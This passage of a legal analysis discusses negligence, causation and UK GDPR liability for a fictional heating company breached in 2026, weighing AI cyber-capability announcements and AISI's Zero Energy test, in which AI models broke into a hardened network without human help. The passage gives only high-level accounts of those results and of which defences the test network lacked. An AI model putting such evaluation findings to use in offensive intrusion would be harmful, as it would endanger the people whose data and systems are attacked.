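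No capability announcement would have saved Eldred's claim. The position would be different if a similar attack had physically injured a patient, because Oregon treats foreseeable bodily harm under ordinary negligence principles. Schwabe, a law firm, explains that even people who were never a doctor's patients may now sue if the doctor's carelessness foreseeably injures them. In Oregon, Calder could therefore owe a duty to the man in hospital but not to the defrauded customer, and an announcement that such attacks are likely would be useful evidence in the injured man's case.

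Illinois has not settled the question. In 2018 the federal appeals court in Chicago dismissed a claim against the grocery chain Schnuck, and an article in Illinois Lawyer Now argues that this settled the matter against claimants. But that court was only predicting state law, and Illinois judges need not agree. In *Flores v Aon* (2023), an Illinois appeal court recognised a duty, holding that a later change to the state's data statute had altered the law. In June 2025 the same court partly revived a class action by former employees of a sweet manufacturer whose social security and bank details had been stolen (Illinois State Bar Association, *Olson v. Ferrara Candy Company*, 2025).

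Illinois judges decide whether to recognise a duty by considering how foreseeable and how likely the injury was, how burdensome it would be to prevent, and the consequences of placing that burden on the defendant. Another article in Illinois Lawyer Now reports that in *Martin v Fifth Third Bank* (2026), a wire fraud case, the court held that this test applies to banks even when the victim is not their customer. A capability announcement is relevant to foreseeability and likelihood, so it could affect the result more directly in Illinois than in England or Oregon.

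### Would publicity create a duty to everyone?

If a warning to every business makes an attack foreseeable to every business, anyone with a computer would seem to owe a duty based on foreseeability to anyone a hacker might harm through it. Judges have long resisted so broad a duty, which is why Georgia's Supreme Court rejected a duty to all the world and the majority in *Michael* worried about a duty with no rational limit.

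For data theft, the objection is weaker than it sounds. The people who could sue Calder are the 60,000 whose details it chose to collect, and nothing Anthropic publishes makes that number larger. Publicity changes how much care Calder must take for people it already owes a duty. Eldred similarly argued in Oregon that his class was a finite group of patients, and he lost. But the court said the size of the class was irrelevant, so it objected to the kind of loss and would have done the same for a single patient.

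The objection is much stronger when the victim is a stranger. Suppose the intruder uses Calder's server to drain the bank account of a dental practice that has never dealt with Calder. In England the practice would have to fit its claim within one of Lord Goff's exceptions, and the only plausible one is that Calder left in place a danger that others could exploit. In Georgia it could not allege a special relationship, and in Oregon its loss is purely financial. In Pennsylvania it could argue that connecting a badly maintained computer to the internet is conduct that puts others at risk, just as storing employees' data was in *Dittman*. A judge there would need a reason not to extend the duty to every internet user. The obvious one is that UPMC had demanded the data from the people who sued it, while Calder had asked the dental practice for nothing.

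If the stranger is a hospital patient, and the attack launched from Calder's server shuts down equipment she depends on, her injury is physical, and in a state like Oregon an announcement may do much to make it foreseeable. Of all the strangers who might sue, she has the strongest argument that Calder owed her a duty. She would then have to prove that securing Calder's server would have made any difference, since the attacker could have used any of thousands of others.

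## Causation when the attack used a flaw nobody knew about

A claimant who proves carelessness must also show that the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers in England and America call this the "but for" test. On New Year's Day 1966, three night watchmen arrived at a London hospital, vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty sent word that they should go home and call their own doctors. One of them, William Barnett, died a few hours later because somebody had put arsenic in the tea. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), the judge found the doctor negligent, but Barnett's widow lost because the hospital could not have given him the antidote in time.

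Damages are all or nothing, however narrowly a claimant passes or fails the test. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a hospital took five days to diagnose a boy's hip injury, and there was a 75% chance that he would have been disabled even with prompt treatment. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of his damages for the lost chance, but the House of Lords overturned the award. If an expert says that round-the-clock monitoring would have caught 40% of intrusions like the one at Calder before the intruder copied anything, all 60,000 customers fail on that precaution, whereas they all pass if the figure is 60%. Many American states compensate claimants for a lost chance, but mostly in claims against doctors.

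The court judges foresight by what Calder could have known in November 2026, but it can use anything known by the date of the trial to decide whether a precaution would have worked. It can therefore use a test of AI models published in December to decide whether the step Calder left out would have stopped the intruder, but not to find that Calder should have been more worried in November.

### The criminal's part in the loss

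Calder might argue that the intruder's crime broke the causal link between Calder's conduct and the loss. This argument rarely succeeds when the defendant was at fault for failing to guard against that crime. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the front door unlocked for about two hours, and a thief took a diamond bracelet. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was what he should have guarded against.

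In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), by contrast, council workmen broke a water main and undermined a house. The occupants moved out, and squatters wrecked the empty building. The council had to pay for the subsidence but not for the damage the squatters did, because its workmen had been careless about digging and nobody had relied on them to keep intruders out. Calder is in the decorator's position if it owed its customers a duty to protect their data, but whether it owed that duty is the harder question in England.

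The customer who lost £4,000 must also connect the theft to her loss. The intruder probably sold her details to somebody else, who sent the fake bill, and she paid it herself. Each step was foreseeable, since criminals steal bank details to use them, and a person who is deceived into paying has not freely chosen to lose her money. Her main difficulty may be proving that the fraudster got her details from Calder. She has probably been a victim of other data breaches, and each one makes it harder to trace the fraud to one company. The fraudster quoted her Calder account number, which helps her show the link.

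### The kind of damage and the way it happened

The Privy Council decided the first lawsuit over the fire in Sydney Harbour in *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), known as *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*. Until then, English courts had followed *In re Polemis* (1921). In that case, stevedores carelessly let a plank fall into a ship's hold, where it caused a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected a spark, but the charterers had to pay for the whole ship because the fire was a direct result of the carelessness.

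The Privy Council thought it unjust that someone who had done trivial, foreseeable harm should also pay for a disaster that no sensible person would have expected. The oil had foreseeably fouled the dock's slipways, but that did not make the defendant liable for the fire. Viscount Simonds warned against judging by hindsight, since "after the event even a fool is wise". But he added that a defendant should not escape liability, however indirect the damage, if he could reasonably have foreseen the events that led to it. That helps Calder's customers, because a criminal's attack was a foreseeable event that led to their loss.

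Under this rule, each kind of loss must itself have been foreseeable. Proof that fraud was foreseeable doesn't help the man in hospital, who has to rely on Calder's list of vulnerable households to show that his harm was foreseeable.

The precise course of events matters much less, as the House of Lords established in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). The Scottish courts had rejected a burned boy's claim because nobody could have foreseen that a paraffin lamp would explode. The House of Lords allowed the claim, and Lord Reid explained that a known source of danger had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

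Lord Reid contrasted this with the arrival of something new, using an earlier case in which a man dropped an urn of hot tea near some children. If a falling ceiling had upset the urn instead, he said, the owners of the building would not have been liable merely for failing to move the children away, even though doing so would have saved them.

A zero-day in Calder's remote-access software is much more like the lamp than the ceiling. Anyone who connects such software to the internet knows that intruders try to get in through it, even if nobody yet knows how. A case like the ceiling would be one where a dishonest engineer at one of Calder's suppliers copies the records on a night when an overdue update would, by chance, have locked him out. The update would have saved the data, but it was meant to keep out a different sort of thief.

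Judges have been inconsistent about how broadly to define a kind of damage. Merrills, a law lecturer writing about a decade after *The Wagon Mound*, thought that later judgments had brought back some of the refinements that case was supposed to have removed. In *Tremain v Pike* (1969), a farm worker caught a rare disease from rats' urine, and the judge treated this as different in kind from a rat bite. Calder's argument that it expected theft and not a shutdown depends on the same kind of narrow definition. The argument would probably fail for an attack in 2026, since criminals had been shutting down companies' systems for ransom for years.

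### Three attacks on Calder

Which precaution the customers argue was missing depends on how the intruder got in. The intruder could have used a zero-day, for which no fix existed; a flaw whose fix had been out for 19 days, as in the original story; or an employee's stolen password.

| Precaution Calder left out | Zero-day | Fix out for 19 days | Stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt updates | No effect | Prevents the attack, if installed before the intruder arrives | No effect |
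| Second login check | Usually no effect | Usually no effect | Probably prevents the attack |
| Separate systems (segmentation) | Limits the loss | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Monitoring, with someone to respond | Limits the loss, may prevent it | Limits the loss, may prevent it | Limits the loss, may prevent it |
| Offline list of vulnerable households | Protects the man in hospital | Protects the man in hospital | Protects the man in hospital |

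The attack used a zero-day, so Calder had no fix to install and the customers have to drop their complaint about updates. Before April 2026, many of them would have had little left to argue. The announcements help them because Anthropic reported thousands of zero-days in widely used software. A careful company should now assume that intruders will sometimes get through its outer defences, and consider what they will find inside.

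Segmentation might have kept the attacker in one part of the network. Whether that helps a particular claimant depends on which part. If he had reached the customer records but not the booking system, the man in hospital would have been fine, but the customer with the fake bill would have been no better off.

It is hard to argue that better monitoring would have prevented the theft, because an intruder can copy a list of 60,000 names and bank details in less than a minute. An alarm that goes off when the copying starts is too late. The customers need an expert to say that the alarm would have sounded earlier, while the intruder was still looking around, and that somebody would have acted on it. Calder may reply that nobody would have answered an alarm at three in the morning, but that doesn't help it if a careful company would have had someone on call. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health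 Authority* (1997), a doctor who had failed to attend a sick child argued that she would not have given the life-saving treatment anyway. The House of Lords held that this would not excuse her if withholding the treatment would itself have been negligent.

Monitoring helps the case of the man in hospital more, because a quick response could have shortened the four-day shutdown. His doctors would have to say whether one cold night instead of three would have kept him out of hospital. But he has a stronger argument that Calder should have kept a printed list of vulnerable households and a telephone, which would have let it send an engineer on the first day. The Five Eyes agencies had told companies in June to rehearse for an incident, and an hour's rehearsal would probably have revealed the need for the list.

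**The fix that was 19 days old.** Here the precaution is prompt updating. Meeting the 14-day limit in Cyber Essentials would have prevented the attack if the intruder first got in after day 14, so the customers need to know when he got in, not just when the bookings stopped. The two dates can be far apart, and Equifax's intruders went unnoticed for 76 days. If Calder's intruder got in three days after the fix came out and waited a fortnight, an update on day 14 would have been too late to keep him out. Calder's logs, if it kept any, should show when he got in. The customers could also argue that Calder should have set a shorter deadline for that one piece of software, or that it should have monitored its systems for intruders.

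Calder might also say that an attacker equipped with a frontier model would have found another way in. The announcements make this more plausible than it used to be, but whether it is true depends on the attacker. A criminal who scans the whole internet for one known flaw passes over companies that have fixed it, while someone who wanted Calder's records in particular would have kept trying. Most criminals who attack heating companies are scanning for a known flaw, and a judge is unlikely to accept Calder's argument without evidence that its systems had a second weakness.

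If the attacker used a stolen password, the announcements change almost nothing. Security advisers were recommending a second login check, such as a code on the employee's phone, long before Mythos. That precaution would probably have prevented the attack, although some criminals trick employees into handing over the code as well.

Attacks like this can be enormous without AI. In 2024 criminals stole data from at least 165 organisations that used the cloud company Snowflake, and Mandiant found that they had used stolen passwords on accounts that didn't require a second login check. Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025) reported that a federal judge in Montana had let parents and students from Los Angeles continue with their negligence claims. In this version, Calder's customers should leave AI out of their case, because raising it would invite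 Calder to argue that the attacker was unstoppable when the intruder needed only a password.

### Too new or too good to stop

An organisation that has suffered an AI-driven attack can argue that it could not have foreseen the attack, or that no reasonable precaution would have stopped it. Publicity about AI weakens the first defence but can strengthen the second.

By November 2026, it was already hard for a company to argue that it could not have foreseen an AI-driven attack. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review pointed out that Anthropic had reported a large-scale attack on technology companies, banks, manufacturers and government agencies, carried out without substantial human intervention. Simon and colleagues expect companies to struggle to defend themselves, in court or against a regulator, by arguing that the threat was new. *Hughes* supports the same conclusion, because a company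 that should have foreseen an intruder cannot avoid liability by showing that his methods were new.

Defendants who argue that no precaution would have stopped the attack got their best evidence on 1 December. In April AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would beat good defences. It then built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counted 12 successes in 12 runs for the newer model. The five hours in that headline are not typical, since Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

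Calder's lawyers could use this effectively when questioning the customers' expert. The network had separate zones for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automatic protection on its computers. That is more than a court would expect of a heating company, and a criminal could have beaten it for very little money. If the customers say that segmentation would have kept the intruder out of the records, Zero Energy is evidence that it might not have.

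But the network lacked several precautions that the customers might name. Nobody was monitoring it or available to respond to an alarm, Zorz reports, and its software updates dated from before September 2026. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models skip a stage of the attack. In April AISI had said it planned to test networks with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Until AISI publishes such a test, Calder has no comparable evidence that monitoring would have failed. An attack that takes 15 hours also gives a person on call some time to notice it.

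Calder would also have to show that its intruder had a model this good, and it would be guessing if it could not say what tools the intruder used. AISI tested the models with their safeguards turned off, and paying customers do not get them that way. Safeguards would not stop a criminal using an open-weight model, but those models were months behind the best closed ones, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run at Zero Energy.

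Defenders have these models too. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several of them to search a test copy of their own research platform for mistakes, and fixed several real ones, including a cloud setting that let an attacker impersonate other users. This is fairly strong evidence against a claim by a bank or software company that nothing could be done. The evidence is weaker for Calder, which has no engineers to run such a search.

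The deeper problem with the defence is that it applies only to precautions meant to keep an intruder out. Suppose 20,000 of Calder's 60,000 records belonged to people who had left years earlier. Deleting those records would have protected those people however capable the attacker was, just as the printed list would have protected the man in hospital. The more convincingly Calder argues that nobody could have kept the intruder out, the harder it becomes to explain why it left so much for him to find. Claimants who expect this defence should therefore plead at least one precaution that still works once an intruder is inside.

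For attacks after 2 December, a defendant's claim that it was surprised is even weaker, because Britain's NCSC responded to Zero Energy by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. After that, a large company can hardly say it thought a well-built network was enough.

### The losses that count

Even a customer who proves all this may have suffered a loss that negligence law does not compensate. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), the leading English illustration, contractors digging up a road cut the power cable to a steelworks. The factory recovered the value of the metal that spoiled in its furnace and the lost profit on that metal, but not the profit on four more batches it could not process while the power was off. The spoiled metal was damaged property, but the lost profit on the other batches was pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to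 the claimant or damage to the claimant's property.

The £4,000 is also pure economic loss, which gives an English customer another reason to rely on data-protection law. She may not need to sue anybody, because British payment rules have required banks since October 2024 to refund most people whom a fraudster tricks into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. If her bank refunds her, the bank bears the loss, and its relationship with Calder is no closer than hers was.

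A business customer whose restaurant closed for a weekend because Calder could not take its call is in the same position as the steelworks with its four lost batches. The man in hospital can recover for his illness and for the lost earnings and care costs that follow from it.

The sleepless customers' negligence claims fail in English law, as the asbestos workers' claims did in *Rothwell*, unless the customers' distress amounts to a recognised psychiatric illness. American courts are also reluctant to compensate distress without physical injury, with exceptions that vary by state.

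The Constitution requires claimants in American federal courts to first show "standing", meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *TransUnion v Ramirez* (2021), a credit-reporting company had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent the misleading reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses. The US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only those 1,853 had standing to claim damages for the company's careless procedures. The other people's false alerts had stayed in its files, and a risk of future harm alone was not enough for damages.

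Most victims of a data breach are in a similar position to the people whose files stayed in the drawer, at least until somebody uses or publishes the stolen data. In *Clemens v ExecuPharm* (2022), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a former employee sue after a criminal group called Clop posted her data online. The court reasoned that the risk of fraud was imminent and that she had already suffered distress and spent money protecting herself.

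The same group, also spelled Cl0p, used a zero-day to attack the file-transfer program MOVEit in May 2023 but did not publish the stolen data until 15 August. On 6 February 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed every lawsuit filed before 15 August 2023 because those claimants could not plausibly connect any harm to the attack, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026).

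A capability announcement does little to establish standing. It shows that break-ins have become easier, but the court needs to know what happened to the claimant's data after the break-in. Defendants raise standing early. After a data breach at the analytics company Mixpanel in November 2025, people whose OpenAI accounts were allegedly affected sued both Mixpanel and OpenAI. Alston & Bird report that Mixpanel disputed their standing as well as their negligence claim. OpenAI tried to send its part of the dispute to individual arbitration.

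Some statutes remove the need to prove a loss. California's privacy law lets people claim $100 to $750 each when a business's failure to maintain reasonable security exposes certain unencrypted data, as Simon and colleagues note. For 60,000 people, that comes to between $6 million and $45 million. The claimants still have to show that the poor security led to the theft, so a company breached through a zero-day would defend itself in much the same way as Calder. In federal court, they would also need standing, even when suing under a statute. State courts are not bound by the federal standing rule, and if a company moves a case from state to federal court and then proves that the claimants lack standing, the federal court will usually send it back.

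## Data-protection enforcement and the state of the art

Calder's English customers can claim without relying on negligence, under data-protection law, which requires every organisation that handles personal data to keep it secure. They need not argue about whether Calder owed them a duty, and they can claim for distress as well as lost money. They would still have to address how careful Calder should have been, and Britain's data-protection regulator has recently answered that question at length for other companies.

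The obligation comes from Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union on 25 May 2018. Britain kept the wording in its own UK GDPR after Brexit, so a heating company in Lyon has the same obligation as Calder. Article 32 covers controllers, which decide why and how they use personal data, and processors, which handle it for controllers. Both must take security measures appropriate to the risk to individuals. In choosing them, they must consider the state of the art, the cost, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of what they do with the data.

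Three British fines show how this works. The Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2025), fined the software company Advanced £3,076,320 after attackers took records on 79,404 people in August 2022 from products it ran for health and care providers. It was the regulator's first fine on a data processor, according to Digital Health's *Reduced fine of £3m imposed on Advanced following cyber attack* (2025). The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) to the outsourcing company Capita fined it £14 million over a March 2023 attack that exposed 6,656,037 people's records. The ICO's *Penalty Notice to South Staffordshire Plc & South Staffordshire Water Plc* (2026) fined the water company and its parent £963,900 after an intruder published data on 633,887 people.

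### How each factor takes in a new threat

A capability announcement bears most directly on risk. Article 32 defines risk by likelihood and severity, the P and L of Hand's formula, but only harm to individuals counts. The elderly man's three nights without heat therefore matter a great deal, while Calder's lost bookings are irrelevant. If AI makes an attack more likely, security that was appropriate in 2025 can be too weak in 2026 under the same wording. Article 24 expressly requires controllers to review their measures and update them where necessary.

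The state of the art concerns what defenders can do. In a 1978 case about a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court placed the German version of the phrase between generally accepted practice and the latest scientific knowledge. On that reading, a precaution can count before most companies have adopted it, as the radios did in *The T. J. Hooper*.

In Advanced's case, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) judged the state of the art by an international security standard, the 14-day patching deadline in Cyber Essentials, and 2018 advice from the National Cyber Security Centre to use multi-factor authentication. The ICO cited the version of Cyber Essentials in force on the day of the attack, so when the scheme's publishers shorten a deadline, the state of the art changes for everyone without legislation. An AI security product that went on sale in the summer of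 2026 is far from being an established standard of that kind.

Cost can excuse a company from taking a precaution, and the company's size and resources count for more in data-protection law than in negligence. The ICO accepted that restricting administrators' accounts across Capita's network would have been complex and potentially costly, but expected more of Capita than of a smaller organisation. Allnutt and Wijesuriya (2025), two lawyers at DAC Beachcroft, similarly thought in *A false sense of security* that a small charity was unlikely to need a multinational bank's defences. That helps Calder. Advanced could not plead cost because it already owned the scanning software it had failed to use and had tested a second login check the year before the attack. If AI makes scanning and monitoring cheap, Calder and other companies will find it harder to plead cost.

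The release of a new model does not change a company's data, but the nature of that data affects how much the company must do in response. Advanced held medical records, and the thieves took details of how to get into the homes of 890 people. Capita ignored the sensitivity of its data when it chose which systems to test for weaknesses, and the Commissioner treated that as a failure to assess risk under Article 32(2). Calder holds sensitive data on a smaller scale because it records which customers are elderly or ill, so a rise in the likelihood of attack requires more of Calder than of a firm the same size that holds only names and addresses.

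### Who has to prove that the security was appropriate

In 2019 hackers broke into Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and published data on more than six million people. One of those people, whom the courts called VB, sued for about €510 over the fear that somebody would misuse the data. A Bulgarian court dismissed the claim, partly because VB had not proved what was wrong with the agency's security. The appeal reached the EU's Court of Justice, which gave judgment in December 2023 in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21).

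The judges held that a successful attack does not by itself show that the measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not eliminate it, so a national court must assess the actual measures against the actual risks. But in a claim for compensation, the judges held, the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate. It cannot avoid paying merely because a criminal caused the damage, and must prove that it was in no way responsible for the event. They added that fear that personal data will be misused can itself be damage, if the national court finds the fear well founded.

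If the intruder had used a zero-day, Calder could rely on the first part of the ruling and argue that reasonable security does not stop every attack. On the original facts, it would have to justify the 19 days. Weak evidence about Calder's update policy would hurt the customers in an ordinary negligence claim, where they have the burden of proof, but would hurt Calder under C-340/21. After the warnings of April and June, Calder would need a better justification than that it had always updated monthly.

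English courts may take the ruling into account but need not follow it, because it came after Brexit. The Court of Appeal took a similar position on fear in *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), where a pensions administrator had posted police officers' benefit statements to old addresses. The court held that the officers could claim for fear of what might happen to their data if the fear was objectively well founded, and that the claim did not have to meet a threshold of seriousness. Calder's sleepless customers, who would get nothing in negligence, have a better case than the officers did, because a criminal certainly has their bank details. A similar group is already claiming over the South Staffordshire attack. Leigh Day's *Lawyers of data breach victims welcome almost £1 million fine* (2026) reports that the law firm was acting for more than 6,500 customers, some claiming for anxiety or distress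 and some for financial loss.

### What a company should have known

A company can infringe Article 32 without knowing of a danger, since the test is whether its security was appropriate. Knowledge matters more to the fine, because the Commissioner has to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent. In the EU, the Court of Justice held in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) that an authority may fine only intentional or negligent infringements. The Commissioner's reasoning about negligence is therefore the closest thing in data-protection law to a judge's choice of a date of knowledge.

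In Advanced's case, the ICO used published alerts about Zerologon, a Windows flaw that lets an intruder take control of a whole network. Microsoft released a fix on 11 August 2020. On 25 September the NCSC warned that attackers were exploiting the flaw and urged organisations to update. The American standards agency NIST gave it the maximum severity score. An intruder probably used it against Advanced nearly two years later, after logging in through a portal without multi-factor authentication. The ICO found that Advanced knew of the flaw from August or September 2020, and should also have known of the alerts from Microsoft, the NCSC and NIST, and therefore how urgent the fix was.

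Those alerts named one product, one flaw and one remedy, so the equivalent for Calder would be its software supplier's notice of the fix, not the Mythos announcement.

Advanced also could not say whether it had ever installed the fix on the affected server, because it had kept no accurate record and had overwritten the evidence when it rebuilt the system. The Commissioner counted the missing evidence among his reasons for finding an infringement, and the result on this point would have been the same under C-340/21.

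The most damaging evidence against Capita came from tests it had commissioned, in which specialists tried to break into its systems. Three times between August 2022 and February 2023, they reported that powerful administrators' accounts could log in to ordinary servers, where an intruder could steal their credentials. They recommended separating the accounts into tiers. Capita fixed the problem in one tested part of the business on the day the attack began, but had not fixed it in another. It told the ICO that it could not analyse the test reports together because its divisions ran separately. The Commissioner replied that Capita's written policy required staff to send the reports to a central security office. He concluded that Capita must have known, or ought to have known, that the weakness existed elsewhere in its network.

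He could show that the precaution was standard without the internal reports, because the NCSC had recommended tiered accounts on 8 February 2018 and published further advice in September 2020, and Microsoft had also recommended them.

Capita's second failing was its slow response to security alerts. Within ten minutes of an employee downloading a malicious file on 22 March 2023, Capita's software raised a high-priority alert. Capita aimed to answer such alerts within an hour, but took 58 hours to isolate the computer. The intruder had reached a powerful administrator's account after little more than four hours. Capita often had only one analyst per shift, and in every month since November 2022 it had met its target for fewer than 30% of these alerts.

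Capita objected that the one-hour target was an internal ambition, not a legal obligation. The Commissioner thought it well within his powers to consider the target, and also compared it with the response times of 16 similar services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours. A company that adopts the 24-hour deadline some law firms recommended in 2026 should therefore make sure it can meet it, because a missed target, though not proof of an infringement, would be strong evidence against the company.

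He also used published measurements of how fast attackers move. Microsoft had reported in 2014 that intruders try to take control of a network within 48 hours. He cited "recent commentary" from the security company CrowdStrike that attackers now needed an average of 1 hour and 58 minutes to move from the first computer to another, and concluded that organisations must respond to alerts quickly. If general statistics on attackers' speed can show how quickly Capita should have reacted, then Anthropic's report that Mythos wrote a working exploit for a published flaw in 31 minutes could help to show how quickly Calder should update. It would be weaker evidence than CrowdStrike's figure, because it describes a test rather than real attacks.

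South Staffordshire had much older problems. A phishing email let the intruder in on 11 September 2020, and he did nothing noticeable until May 2022. The company discovered him that July because its computers were running slowly. ICO investigators found four failings:

- It had not restricted administrators' accounts to the access they needed.
- In December 2021 its outside security contractor was monitoring only 5% of its systems.
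- It was still running Windows Server 2003, for which Microsoft had ended support in July 2015.
- It had run no scans for weaknesses between September 2020 and May 2022, and two of its most important servers lacked the Zerologon fix.

The Commissioner relied on NCSC guidance for the first three and to explain the fourth, but he gave the dates in December 2025 when his staff viewed the web pages, not the dates when the NCSC published them. His decision on Capita shows that the page about administrators' accounts had existed since 2018. The South Staffordshire decision does not show what the company could have read on the other pages in 2020. In a contested negligence claim, the customers would need to prove what those pages said at the time, because a judge must not judge an old accident by later knowledge. No such proof was needed here because South Staffordshire had admitted the infringements.

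### Is this hindsight?

Allnutt and Wijesuriya think the approach is unfair to organisations. When the Commissioner fined British Airways £20 million over a 2018 attack, he drew on NCSC and NIST publications and even on white papers from technology companies. Allnutt and Wijesuriya argue that a regulator who already knows how an attack happened can easily find a document that the organisation could easily have missed at the time. They also observe that the Commissioner often treats a flaw's entry in the public register as implying that the organisation knew it should have fixed the flaw. They worry that the requirement of "appropriate" security could become liability for every successful attack.

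The three fines are poor examples of that danger. Advanced had nearly two years to fix a flaw with the highest possible severity score, Capita had reports from its own consultants, and South Staffordshire was using software that had been unsupported for seven years. The criticism is stronger when an organisation with decent security misses one flaw among the hundreds its suppliers announce. In 2026 a regulator might also choose, from a long list of warnings about AI, the one that best fits the attack on such an organisation.

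No tribunal has tested the Commissioner's reasoning in these three decisions. Advanced, Capita and South Staffordshire all agreed not to appeal in return for a discount. The decisions are good evidence of what the Commissioner will do, but weaker evidence of how a judge would rule.

| | Advanced | Capita | South Staffordshire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, after seriousness and turnover | £4,524,000 | £70,226,400 | £2,231,250 |
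| After the company's conduct | £3,845,400 | £58,118,400 | £1,785,000 |
| After a check on proportionality | £3,845,400 | £20,300,000 | £1,606,500 |
| Discount for settling | 20% | About 31% | 40% |
| Fine | £3,076,320 | £14,000,000 | £963,900 |

The Commissioner greatly reduced Capita's fine at the third stage, mainly because of its finances, its admission of liability, and because two companies in the group were paying for the same failings. He had proposed £45 million in April 2025. He had also proposed £6.09 million for Advanced, and reduced it partly because he found no evidence of actual harm to the people whose data was stolen. South Staffordshire got the biggest settlement discount because it settled before he had formally proposed a fine.

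His published reasons for reducing a penalty do not include the attacker's skill. When Capita claimed that it was the victim of a state-sponsored attack, he replied that such an attacker would have the resources to exploit the stolen data. He had told British Airways that its attack was not sophisticated enough to "negate" its responsibilities, which leaves open the possibility that a more sophisticated attack could. The first company with a real chance of making that argument would be one that can show it had every ordinary control in place and was still breached by something like the models in AISI's Zero Energy test.

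### The Commissioner's advice on AI

The Commissioner addressed AI directly on 14 May 2026, a week after he fined South Staffordshire. The ICO's *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) is a blog post for organisations in general and mentions no model or developer. Its statements differ greatly in legal weight.

Only one of them describes the law. The Commissioner wrote that the UK GDPR requires organisations to implement "appropriate technical and organisational measures to protect personal data", a requirement that already applied in 2018.

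The next level is an expectation, worded "we expect", that organisations using or storing personal data will have the five Cyber Essentials controls and will have carried out the actions in the government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, which is addressed to boards. Those controls include the 14-day limit that Calder missed, so it fell short of a published expectation. An expectation in a blog post cannot amend Article 32, and it is not one of the few formal codes that Parliament requires courts to take into account. Calder could in principle show that a different set of measures was appropriate for its risks, but it would need a reason for the difference other than that it updates monthly.

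Almost everything else is advice, which the Commissioner worded with "should" or "could". He said organisations should use a second login check on remote access, monitor for suspicious activity and test their incident plans, and could consider encryption. He told them to apply fixes "in a timely manner" without giving a number of days. But he had already treated the lack of a second login check, poor monitoring and late fixes as infringements when he fined Advanced and South Staffordshire, so a company would be unwise to treat those three precautions as optional. He also advised organisations to keep offline copies of critical documents and to hold no more personal data than necessary, both of which still help once an intruder is inside.

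Slaughter and May (2026), a London law firm, read the post as stricter than it is. It told clients that organisations "must" have implemented the Cyber Essentials controls and the governance code, but the Commissioner had written only that he expected it. The firm also thought that NCSC guidance now often informs the standard of care in security. It is probably right about how the Commissioner behaves, and clients who follow the stricter version will be safer, but a judge would start from the statute.

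The post could also help either side in a dispute over whether AI has changed the threat. A claimant would quote the Commissioner's warning that basic security alone was "not enough" against AI-powered attacks and that layers of defence were essential. A defendant would quote his statement that none of his advice was new and that AI added urgency and speed. Both passages are consistent with his practice of fining companies for missing measures that were already standard. The post by itself therefore poses little risk to a company that has all of those measures in place.

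### American and Australian law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 32, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has instead used a broad ban on unfair business practices. In 2008 and 2009, hackers broke into the network of the Wyndham hotel group three times. The FTC alleged that the hackers took card details from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud. Wyndham replied that the FTC had never told companies what security the law required.

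In *FTC v Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected that defence. The FTC was asking a court to apply the statute, so Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice that its conduct could break the statute, not to notice of the precautions the FTC expected. The statutory test compares the likely harm to consumers with the cost of better security, much as Hand did, and the judges thought a company could make that comparison for itself. They noted that the FTC had published its complaints against other companies and, in 2007, a security guide for businesses. They also thought Wyndham could hardly claim to be surprised after the second break-in.

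By that reasoning, a company hacked in November 2026 cannot object that the FTC never announced how many days companies had to install a fix. Capita made a similar complaint about legal uncertainty to the British regulator, also without success. But *Wyndham* decided only that the case could continue, and the company settled a few months later. Courts are stricter about FTC orders that govern a company's future conduct. In *LabMD v FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit struck down an order to set up a "reasonable" security programme because it was too vague to enforce. A regulator can therefore rely on a standard that changes with the threat when it complains about past conduct, but its orders must be specific.

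California's privacy law lets customers enforce a similar standard themselves. It requires security "appropriate to the nature of the information" and lets customers claim $100 to $750 each without proving loss, a range the state's privacy agency raised for inflation to between $107 and $799 from January 2025. Customers must usually give the business 30 days to fix the problem before claiming these sums, but improving security after a theft does not count as a fix.

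Even if this law applied, not all of Calder's 60,000 customers could use it. A stolen bank account number counts only if the thief also gets a code or password that gives access to the account. A note about someone's illness may count as medical information. The statute also leaves out most small businesses because its revenue threshold is about $26.6 million.

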